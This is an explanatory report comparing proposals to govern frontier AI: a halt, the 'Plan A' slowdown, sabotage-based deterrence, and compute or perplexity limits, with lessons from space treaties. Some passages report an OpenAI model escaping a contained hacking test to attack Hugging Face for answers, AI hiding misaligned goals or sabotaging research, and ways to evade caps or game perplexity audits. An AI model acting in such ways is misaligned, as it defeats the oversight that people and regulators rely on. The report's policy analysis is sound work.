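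Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice, and access is "on a basis of reciprocity". According to Haqq-Misra, no state has ever made such a visit, so nobody knows what would happen if one were refused. Nothing in the treaty lets one country inspect another's satellites in Earth orbit, where the ban on nuclear weapons matters most. The closest provision is Article X, which only requires states to consider requests to observe the flight of space objects.

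### Two standards of liability

The Liability Convention of 1972 sets out a procedure for applying Article VII, with different standards for damage on the ground and in space. If a satellite falls on a house or hits an aircraft in flight, the launching state is absolutely liable. The victim has to show that the satellite caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The launching state can reduce what it owes only by proving that the claimant's side was grossly negligent or meant to cause the damage. If the satellite hits another country's satellite, the launching state pays only if the collision was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible, and the convention does not define fault.

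The difference makes sense because satellite operators have all chosen to take part in a risky activity, while people on the ground have not. Another reason absolute liability would suit AI is that someone harmed by another country's AI system would find it very hard to prove negligence inside a foreign laboratory.

The convention's definition of damage would need more work to cover AI. It covers death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A falling satellite causes this sort of harm, but a country whose payment system failed because of a foreign AI system might struggle to show that its losses qualify.

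Under the convention, a victim's government brings the claim on their behalf through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If talks fail for a year, either side can demand a Claims Commission of three members. Each side appoints one, and together they choose the chair. A government can't block the case by refusing to appoint anyone, because the chair then decides alone. It can still decline to follow the award, which is binding only "if the parties have so agreed" and is otherwise a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

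### The satellite that fell on Canada

The only large test of these rules came on 24 January 1978, when the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over northwestern Canada with a nuclear reactor on board. Canada's account is in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces. The Soviet Union had notified the UN of the launch the previous autumn but didn't warn Canada that the satellite was coming down. Later that day, the Soviet ambassador said the reactor's design should have ensured its complete destruction in the atmosphere. Searchers found radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, including fragments radioactive enough to kill.

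The search and cleanup lasted until October. The sums below are in Canadian dollars, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Phase in 1978 | Cost to Canada | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
| 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Total | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Canada claimed less than half of what it had spent because it left out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway (Schwartz and Berlin, *After the Fall*, 1982). It also left out interest and about $3 million the United States had spent helping. On 2 April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, just under 50 percent of the claim and about 21 percent of Canada's full cost. A Canadian spokesman called this "the best deal we could get" (UPI, 1981).

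The case is a weaker precedent than the payment makes it seem. Canada and the Soviet Union never set up a Claims Commission, so nobody ruled on Canada's argument that radioactive debris on empty land was damage to property, or on whether the cost of looking for debris counted. Schwartz and Berlin note that the settlement didn't expressly acknowledge legal liability. Still, a superpower paid a much weaker neighbor for an accident during the Cold War, without a court to force it. But Canada had unusually good evidence, since one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted that the satellite was theirs. The victim of an AI accident might have only a log file, and the other side could dispute what it meant.

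The settlement took more than three years. That delay is tolerable for a cleanup bill, but liability would not stop a dangerous project in time. It could make governments and their insurers more careful beforehand, if the possible damage were small enough for somebody to pay for.

### The Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords

In 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted a far more ambitious treaty. The Moon Agreement makes the Moon and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Its parties promise to set up an international regime for exploiting these resources when exploitation is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits equitably. Developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploring the Moon would get special consideration. Article 15 also improves on the inspections in the Outer Space Treaty by giving each party the right to check that others are complying,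 without the condition of reciprocity.

The Moon Agreement came into force in 1984 with only five ratifications, and no major launching state has ever joined. Haqq-Misra reports that most scholars consider it a failed treaty and gives the duty to redistribute as one of the reasons. The timing probably hurt too, because by 1979 the United States had landed on the Moon six times and the Soviet Union had never landed anyone, so it was clear which countries would have to share and which would receive. Joining also meant accepting a regime whose terms nobody had written. An AI treaty that promised to share the benefits of superintelligence "equitably", but left the shares to be decided later, would likewise require the leading countries to commit before they knew how much they would have to give up.

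The Artemis Accords, which NASA launched in 2020, take the opposite approach. They set out principles for civilian activity on the Moon, Mars and other bodies, but they are political commitments and create no new legal duties. They favor countries that want to mine, since signatories affirm that mining doesn't automatically break the ban on national appropriation in Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, finds this hard to square with the treaty, which rules out appropriation "by means of use". Under the Accords' reading, a company can own the ore without its government owning the ground. Article II does not clearly support either reading because its drafters left the term undefined, and it was still undefined when mining became a commercial prospect.

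The approaches can be compared by their membership. *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, gives the treaty figures as of 1 January 2025. *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026), a notice on the website of Ukraine's space center, gives the figure for the Accords as of January 2026.

| Agreement | Year | Participants | What joining mainly involves |
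|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967 | 116 | Giving up territorial claims and nuclear weapons in orbit |
| Liability Convention | 1972 | 100 | Paying for damage |
| Registration Convention | 1975 | 76 | Reporting launches |
| Moon Agreement | 1979 | 17 | Sharing the benefits of lunar resources |
| Artemis Accords | 2020 | 61 | Following non-binding principles |

The Moon Agreement placed its heaviest demands on the countries that could reach the Moon, and none of them joined. The Artemis Accords have 61 signatories, but China and Russia have declined to join. As the Stimson Center puts it, "it doesn't work if only your friends stop at red lights". A 2011 US law had already barred NASA from working with bodies affiliated with the Chinese government, so the Accords were never likely to lead to a deal with Beijing. Counting signatures would be just as misleading for an AI agreement,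 since most states have no frontier developer.

The Outer Space Treaty has many members, including the countries whose membership matters most. The United States and the Soviet Union joined at the start, and China joined in December 1983, nearly 17 years after the treaty opened for signature.

### Has the treaty worked?

Almost 60 years after the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, no known nuclear weapon is stationed in orbit and no country claims to own any of the Moon. The treaty is only part of the reason. Long-range missiles on land and in submarines could already do most of what an orbiting bomb would do, so neither superpower gave up much by complying. Superintelligence is a harder case because the countries that would have to give it up are spending the most to build it.

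The superpowers could also accept such weak verification because a bomb hidden in orbit offered little advantage. When the United States backed the 1963 UN resolution, it judged that its own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the US Department of State. Tracking shows where a satellite is but usually can't show what is inside it. A hidden AI training run might offer a decisive advantage, so an AI agreement would need to provide for checks inside data centers.

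In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing, but had not yet deployed, a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites. President Putin denied any intention to put nuclear weapons in space. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable satellites over a wide area, as a test in 1962 showed when far fewer were in orbit. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit in Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. Thirteen of the council's fifteen members voted in favor and China abstained. Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space.

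Even if the American account is right, Russia has not necessarily broken the Outer Space Treaty. Article IV bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, so a state may design and build one on the ground, and other states have no right to inspect the satellite before launch. The breach occurs only once the weapon is in orbit. A treaty that banned only superintelligence itself would have the same flaw, since no one would breach it until the system existed.

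The Outer Space Treaty has no inspectorate like the IAEA. Barentine and Venkatesan say it lacks real enforcement and a definitive way to resolve disputes, but they still call it the best option so far. Even the mild duty in Article XI has no standard form yet for states to use when they tell the UN and the public about their space activities, which they must do only as far as is "feasible and practicable". According to a United Nations transcript, a working group told the UN's legal subcommittee on space in 2026 that there was general agreement on a draft template, which it hoped to finish at the next session.

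The original plan was to fill such gaps with later treaties, but governments have adopted no new UN space treaty since the Moon Agreement. Another working group is drafting nonbinding recommended principles on space resources and hopes for consensus by 2027 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, 2026). At the same session, a delegate evidently speaking for the United States said that "we do not need further legally binding agreements", according to the UN transcript. Drafters who plan to start AI governance with broad principles and add limits later can expect the same argument, most likely from whichever country is ahead in AI.

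## Choosing between a halt, a managed slowdown and deterrence

Governments have to decide what limits on AI are for before they draft them. They could stop work towards superintelligence, slow it down under joint supervision, or skip a treaty and threaten to sabotage any rival that gets too close to building it. They could also decide that global rules would do more harm than good, which is closer to current US policy. The choice depends largely on how hard they think AI is to control and how long they expect a deal between rivals to last.

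### A halt for as long as it takes

Scher and colleagues would ban everyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement. Other states with leverage over AI development could join later, but the council would stay small so that a few governments could change the rules quickly. This would avoid a problem with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is almost impossible to amend.

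The draft would ban some research as well as large training runs, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips now would need about four in five years, and inspectors would eventually have to check home computers. Some advances are sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

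The research ban would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the agreement harder to verify. Companies could still develop narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

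Waiting until the danger was clearer would also make the rules harder to enforce. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. A halt that starts before then can leave most inference alone.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), usually called Plan A, describes a managed slowdown year by year. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast, and the team puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo.

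The plan is mainly meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds the next one faster. The deal starts in 2029 with a freeze of about six months. During the freeze, engineers convert existing data centers so that they can run models but not train them, and start building new ones that outsiders can monitor. Training then resumes at roughly the pace of recent decades. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the project, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend.

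In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says companies should have to disclose "everything but the model weights", including how they train their models. They would post logs from their training data centers online in real time but keep customers' conversations private. Rival companies and foreign governments could then spot dangerous experiments, and companies that were behind could catch up, so no single firm or country would have a large lead. Some of Kokotajlo's coauthors thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. He disagreed because a company could misbehave between an auditor's monthly visits, and the auditor might mistake a dangerous experiment for safety research.

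Each government would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and object to how other governments regulated theirs. Suppose a Chinese company tested a method that let AI learn much faster on the job but broke existing safety techniques. American experts would see it in the logs. If the Chinese regulator allowed it, Washington could protest, then impose tariffs or other controls. As a last resort, it could disable the data centers that China had built since the deal, and China could do the same to America's.

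Life would still change quickly under Plan A. Once AI can do an expert's job, companies can add workers as fast as they can make chips and robots. Plan A projects that the economy would double every year, and that it would grow even faster if governments didn't cap it. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs, and the rest would live on a government dividend. According to Alexander, the dividend would rise from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. No economy has ever grown this fast, so these figures are much more speculative than the design of the treaty.

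### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Fear of attack might restrain the race to superintelligence without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Delaney summarizes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a great power would see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its survival, so it would attack the project before it succeeded. It could start with covert cyberattacks on data centers and escalate to physical strikes on the chips or the power plants that supply them. If every government expected this, none would have much reason to try for sole control of superintelligence.

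Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires less of governments than a treaty does, since they don't have to admit inspectors or agree on limits. Each government only has to fear what a rival would do with AI, whether or not it believes that AI could escape human control.

But deterrence assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress while they can still stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, identifies this as the key assumption. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other from outside. A government could therefore strike too late, or start a war by bombing a harmless project.

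*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage, so states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it. This is plausible, but it only shows that sabotage is likely and doesn't address the critics' objection that it might come at the wrong time.

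Treaty supporters rely on similar threats. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi describes the plan's threat to disable data centers as a version of MAIM. A treaty could improve deterrence by defining violations and providing for inspections to detect them.

### The case for no global rules

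Someone who shares the Trump administration's dislike of heavy regulation could object to a treaty for two reasons. Global rules could make the United States lose its lead in AI, and they could grant governments powers over technology that they would never give up.

A broader objection is that holding back technology usually does harm. Alexander supports Plan A but takes this objection seriously. He calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", because even small doses lead to avoidable poverty and death. He replies to people who want faster progress, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, that the world would still grow faster under Plan A than they expect it to grow without a slowdown. That reply only works if AI is as powerful as he thinks. He concedes that if AI merely leads to a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".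 In that case, the world would have accepted inspections and restrictions it didn't need.

Governments could also prepare for dangerous AI without restricting it, by hardening computer networks and building defenses against new diseases. Scher and colleagues think this is worth doing but doubt it would be enough. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always be cheaper than defending against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may get powerful AI before defenders have finished fixing vulnerabilities.

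The US position may be less fixed than it looks. Kokotajlo notes that the administration had treated licensing of AI as a terrible idea, then used export controls to stop the deployment of Anthropic's Claude because it feared that users could bypass the model's safeguards. This shows that the government will act quickly when alarmed, but not that it would accept limits on itself in return for limits on China.

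### Can safety research catch up?

The halt and Plan A both assume that extra time would make superintelligence safer. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't be enough, so he is counting on help from AI. A billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in a year, and he finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years.

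Scher and colleagues argue that relying on AI to do this research is an irresponsible gamble. The first AI systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. They might also pursue goals of their own, in which case nobody could trust their results.

Plan A would contain AI systems before trusting them. The systems would run in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. AI from other companies would monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander says this containment would fail against a superintelligence but could work for AI at the level of the best human experts.

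In one discouraging recent case, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of a supposedly contained environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. Guards would be more careful in a facility built for containment, but even there, Kokotajlo himself warns, a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. If people can't tell honest research from sabotage, 100 billion researcher-years of AI research may be worth very little. Plan A therefore depends more on finding ways to check the work than on how much of it AI can do.

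A halt could have the opposite problem, because researchers couldn't study the models it bans. The AI Futures Project has run about ten war games that began with a deal like Plan A. In one, the players restricted compute without seeing what companies used it for. They cut it so far that few people could work with the AI systems, and alignment research hardly advanced. A new government then removed the limits and lost control. Kokotajlo recalls roughly two games that went this way. The games are weak evidence against a halt because supporters of a rival plan devised them. Scher and colleagues would leave existing models running, which would give safety researchers plenty to study. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement adds that some of the most promising alignment research is theoretical and barely uses chips.

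### What a cheat could gain

Under a halt, a secret project can take the lead by making any progress, because everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, the other countries can speed up their own work to stay ahead of it, though they would have to do so carefully because the secret project would probably be copying them.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports another AI Futures Project estimate that allows a rough check: ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion using the hidden 1.5 percent of a country's chips, about one sixty-seventh of its stock, would be about 19 times slower. If the full stock could produce superintelligence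 in a year, the hidden chips would need about 19 years. If the full stock needed only two months, they would need about three years.

The faster AI can improve itself, the less time inspectors have to find a hidden project. Kokotajlo argues this makes a deal more urgent. If a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's giant data centers could do it in a few months, and no deal covers them now.

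The same estimate shows a weakness in Plan A. Companies would keep building data centers throughout the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, everyone would resume racing with far more compute. Forethought compares this to building a city out of dry tinder with a fire outside. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would take, assuming that one in 2030 would have lasted a year.

| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
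|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | about 14 hours |

The plan relies on governments to disable each other's newer data centers before this happens. Forethought doubts that they would. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking, but here it could stop a country from punishing a cheat, because the punishing country would also lose its own data centers and much of its economy. Kokotajlo replies that the damage is deliberate. Governments would accept it only to prevent something worse, and if they weren't frightened enough to act, the danger would probably be smaller. That inference assumes that their fears are accurate, and Kokotajlo himself names regulators wrongly approving a dangerous system as the most likely way for Plan A to fail.

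A deal that collapses could leave the world in more danger than no deal at all. Whether that is a reason to reject the plan depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe with no deal, *s* the chance if the deal holds and *b* the chance if it collapses. The deal reduces the overall risk if its chance of holding is greater than (*b* − *d*)/(*b* − *s*). To take invented numbers, a pessimist who put *d* at 70 percent, *b* at 90 and *s* at 10 should accept a deal with more than a 25 percent chance of holding. An optimist who put *d* at 10 percent, *b* at 50 and *s* at 2 would need a chance above 83 percent. Two governments can therefore agree on how unreliable a deal is and still disagree about whether to accept it.

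Forethought suggests freezing the construction of data centers and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the deal collapsed, new data centers would take time to build. Governments could also lift the freeze later if it turned out to be a mistake, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centers they had already paid for. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative" but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also expects new kinds of AI to be riskier than more copies of a familiar kind, and thinks the safest designs may need ten times as much compute.

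A halt on both training and research would limit, but not eliminate, the means to build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running, so a country that openly quit the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition scrapped the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against scrapping them as a concession to political reality and to keep today's AI in use.

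Open research creates its own opportunities for cheating. Under Plan A, companies would publish new algorithms, and the participating governments would decide which were too dangerous to use. A cheater could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. The commenter who defended theoretical research also predicted that somebody would publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. He would limit sharing to researchers with security clearances. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge claims about safety. Another commenter noted that if only the US and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could use it in secret. Publication would make the two governments easier to monitor, but it would also give everyone else the algorithm. The research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would avoid this dilemma only if it worked.

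### Who gains power

Under a halt, the United States would lose its whole lead. Kokotajlo says that under Plan A it would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. That is true, but the compute lead would shrink. According to Forethought, the US share of the world's compute would fall from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. The US advantage would drop from ten to one to less than two to one. If the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win, and Forethought fears that this could produce a single global dictator. It still judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over by more than it would raise the risk of such a dictatorship.

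Kokotajlo replies that poor security has probably given China most of the algorithms already, and that negotiators could ask for something in return. The concession is also part of why China might sign. He thinks China's leaders currently believe that time is on their side, and that they would want a deal only if they came to fear losing control of AI or realized they weren't catching up. The United States has less reason to bargain while it is ahead, and he guesses that it is less likely than China to want an agreement.

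A treaty could also give governments more power over their own citizens, since a state could misuse its authority to track researchers and monitor computers. Scher and colleagues argue that racing to build superintelligence is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument should appeal most to readers who expect alignment to succeed. Scher and colleagues think it probably won't, and if it fails, those few people would not control the superintelligence either.

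Plan A would not create a global regulator, though critics have accused it of doing so. The American and Chinese governments would still decide which algorithms were safe, and a president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse that power. Kokotajlo argues that published training records would make it hard to build an AI with secret loyalties. Without an intelligence explosion, a company six months behind the leader could also act as a check on it. Neither safeguard is certain to work. In one war game the AI was aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

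The plan also assumes that governments will leave AI to private companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a president who believed in superintelligence wouldn't take over the companies. A takeover would end the competition between companies that is supposed to spread power, though the inspections could continue.

### How each approach would end

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the halt once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence cautiously. They might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first. Nobody knows whether researchers could meet these demanding conditions. If leaders suspected a secret project in the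 meantime, they would have to choose between trusting the halt and racing to build superintelligence themselves.

Plan A ends with governments giving AI the final say over dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. They would do this around 2040, once they were satisfied that their AI was aligned. People would continue to run everyday policy. The aligned AI would then oversee the creation of superintelligence, which Alexander says could wait until 2100 if necessary. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the world adopts the plan, and compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He still recommends the plan because he thinks the current race is more likely than not to end with AI out of human control.

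Deterrence has no planned end, so governments would have to keep watching each other as AI improved, and a single mistake could let someone build superintelligence. With no rules, companies would decide when to build it. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

Supporters of Plan A limit it to about a decade because they don't expect a treaty to last much longer. Alexander points out that the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years, although the START treaties lasted for decades. Kokotajlo says he might favor a complete shutdown if he were convinced a stable agreement could last that long. Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt anyway, since governments can end one early if alignment proves easier than feared.

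## Setting limits on AI training and capability

A halt and a managed slowdown both need a limit that inspectors can measure. An agreement can limit the compute used in a training run, the number of chips in one place, the capabilities of the finished model, or the kind of system or research. Compute and chips are the easiest to measure but the least reliable indicators of danger. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly about whether there is a better measure.

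### Thresholds for compute and chips

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would not need approval. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so a company would need approval to train it again.

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities may look arbitrary, but it makes the ban hard to break. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so in real training an H100 manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. Sixteen of them manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵:

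10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or five years

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would therefore need five years to break the ban, and by then the chips would be badly out of date. But they could enter the range that requires approval in under three weeks without any inspector knowing. A smaller cluster limit wouldn't prevent this, because a single H100 can reach 10²² FLOP in under ten months. The lower threshold depends largely on people obeying the law and applying for approval.

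The ban's threshold is far below the compute used to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to 机器之心's Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often much less. These included models that advanced the frontier. At the same useful speed, a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month and 10²⁴ in seven hours.

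California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model using a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Given McCandlish's figure, some of the strongest models in the world may fall below it. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### What a fixed cap permits after a few years

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, developers under a fixed cap could each year train a model that would have needed three times as much compute the year before. The middle column below shows how much compute a developer would need today to match a model trained at the cap in each later year. The last column shows how low the cap would have to be to hold capability steady.

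| Years from now | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth in today's terms | Cap that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

In a little over four years, a developer could train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today without breaking the ban. If regulators kept lowering the cap to prevent this, after five years it would be below the current monitoring threshold, and a developer could exceed it with 16 chips in about a week.

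The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain and may well have risen. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the four years would shrink to two. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limits on its research. Scher and colleagues concede that models trained at their threshold could be much more capable when an agreement takes effect than when they wrote the draft.

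### Compute that the cap doesn't count

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Generating those attempts is inference, so an inspector who sees chips running a model can't tell from that alone whether the output is going to customers or back into training. A cap on training compute therefore has to count the compute used to generate attempts, or developers will move as much of their training as they can into RL.

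Developers also use compute to run experiments and to generate training data with existing models. Kaplan says this is why compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though the size of a single run has become a poor measure of the result. A company could spend 10²⁶ FLOP producing excellent training data and then train a new model on it with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. To prevent this, a treaty could count all the compute used to make a model, although companies would dispute which experiments belonged to which model.

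A model can also often solve harder problems with the same weights by using more compute at inference. A training cap doesn't limit this, and a strict cap on inference would take away the everyday AI that Scher and colleagues want people to keep.

A developer could evade the cluster limit by linking many small clusters over the internet. Ten clusters of 16 chips, costing about $5 million in total at 2025 prices, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, and a hundred could do it in 18 days. Slow connections would lengthen both times, though less so as methods for training across distant sites improve. The limit would be harder to evade if it covered all the chips under one owner's control as well as those in one building.

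### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

If better algorithms make compute a poor measure, regulators could try to measure what the algorithms and compute produce. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the two tokens that actually came next. To get the perplexity, we invert these probabilities, multiply them and take the square root because there are two tokens, which gives √(2 × 8) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2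 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for a perplexity of 4 and 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. When OpenAI tested its models on its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 48 percent for the unreleased model.

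Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within these limits until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the log score reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

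That could happen soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the faster rate, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.7 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. A limit at either level would need agreement by early 2027. But the acceleration may be partly an artifact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry and that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

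On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is harsh, since OpenAI has published the scores that a limit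 would need, but developers have no limit to obey until a number is set.

Even with a numerical limit, companies would need a common way to measure their models against it. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that a per-token comparison would therefore put Anthropic closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. A regulator could, for instance, measure average prediction error per character instead of per token and test every company's models on the same text.

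Cheating would be harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one, so they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

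### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores and explaining why he wouldn't use them as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that perplexity misses everything a model gains from RL. He compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch AI capability index:

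| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

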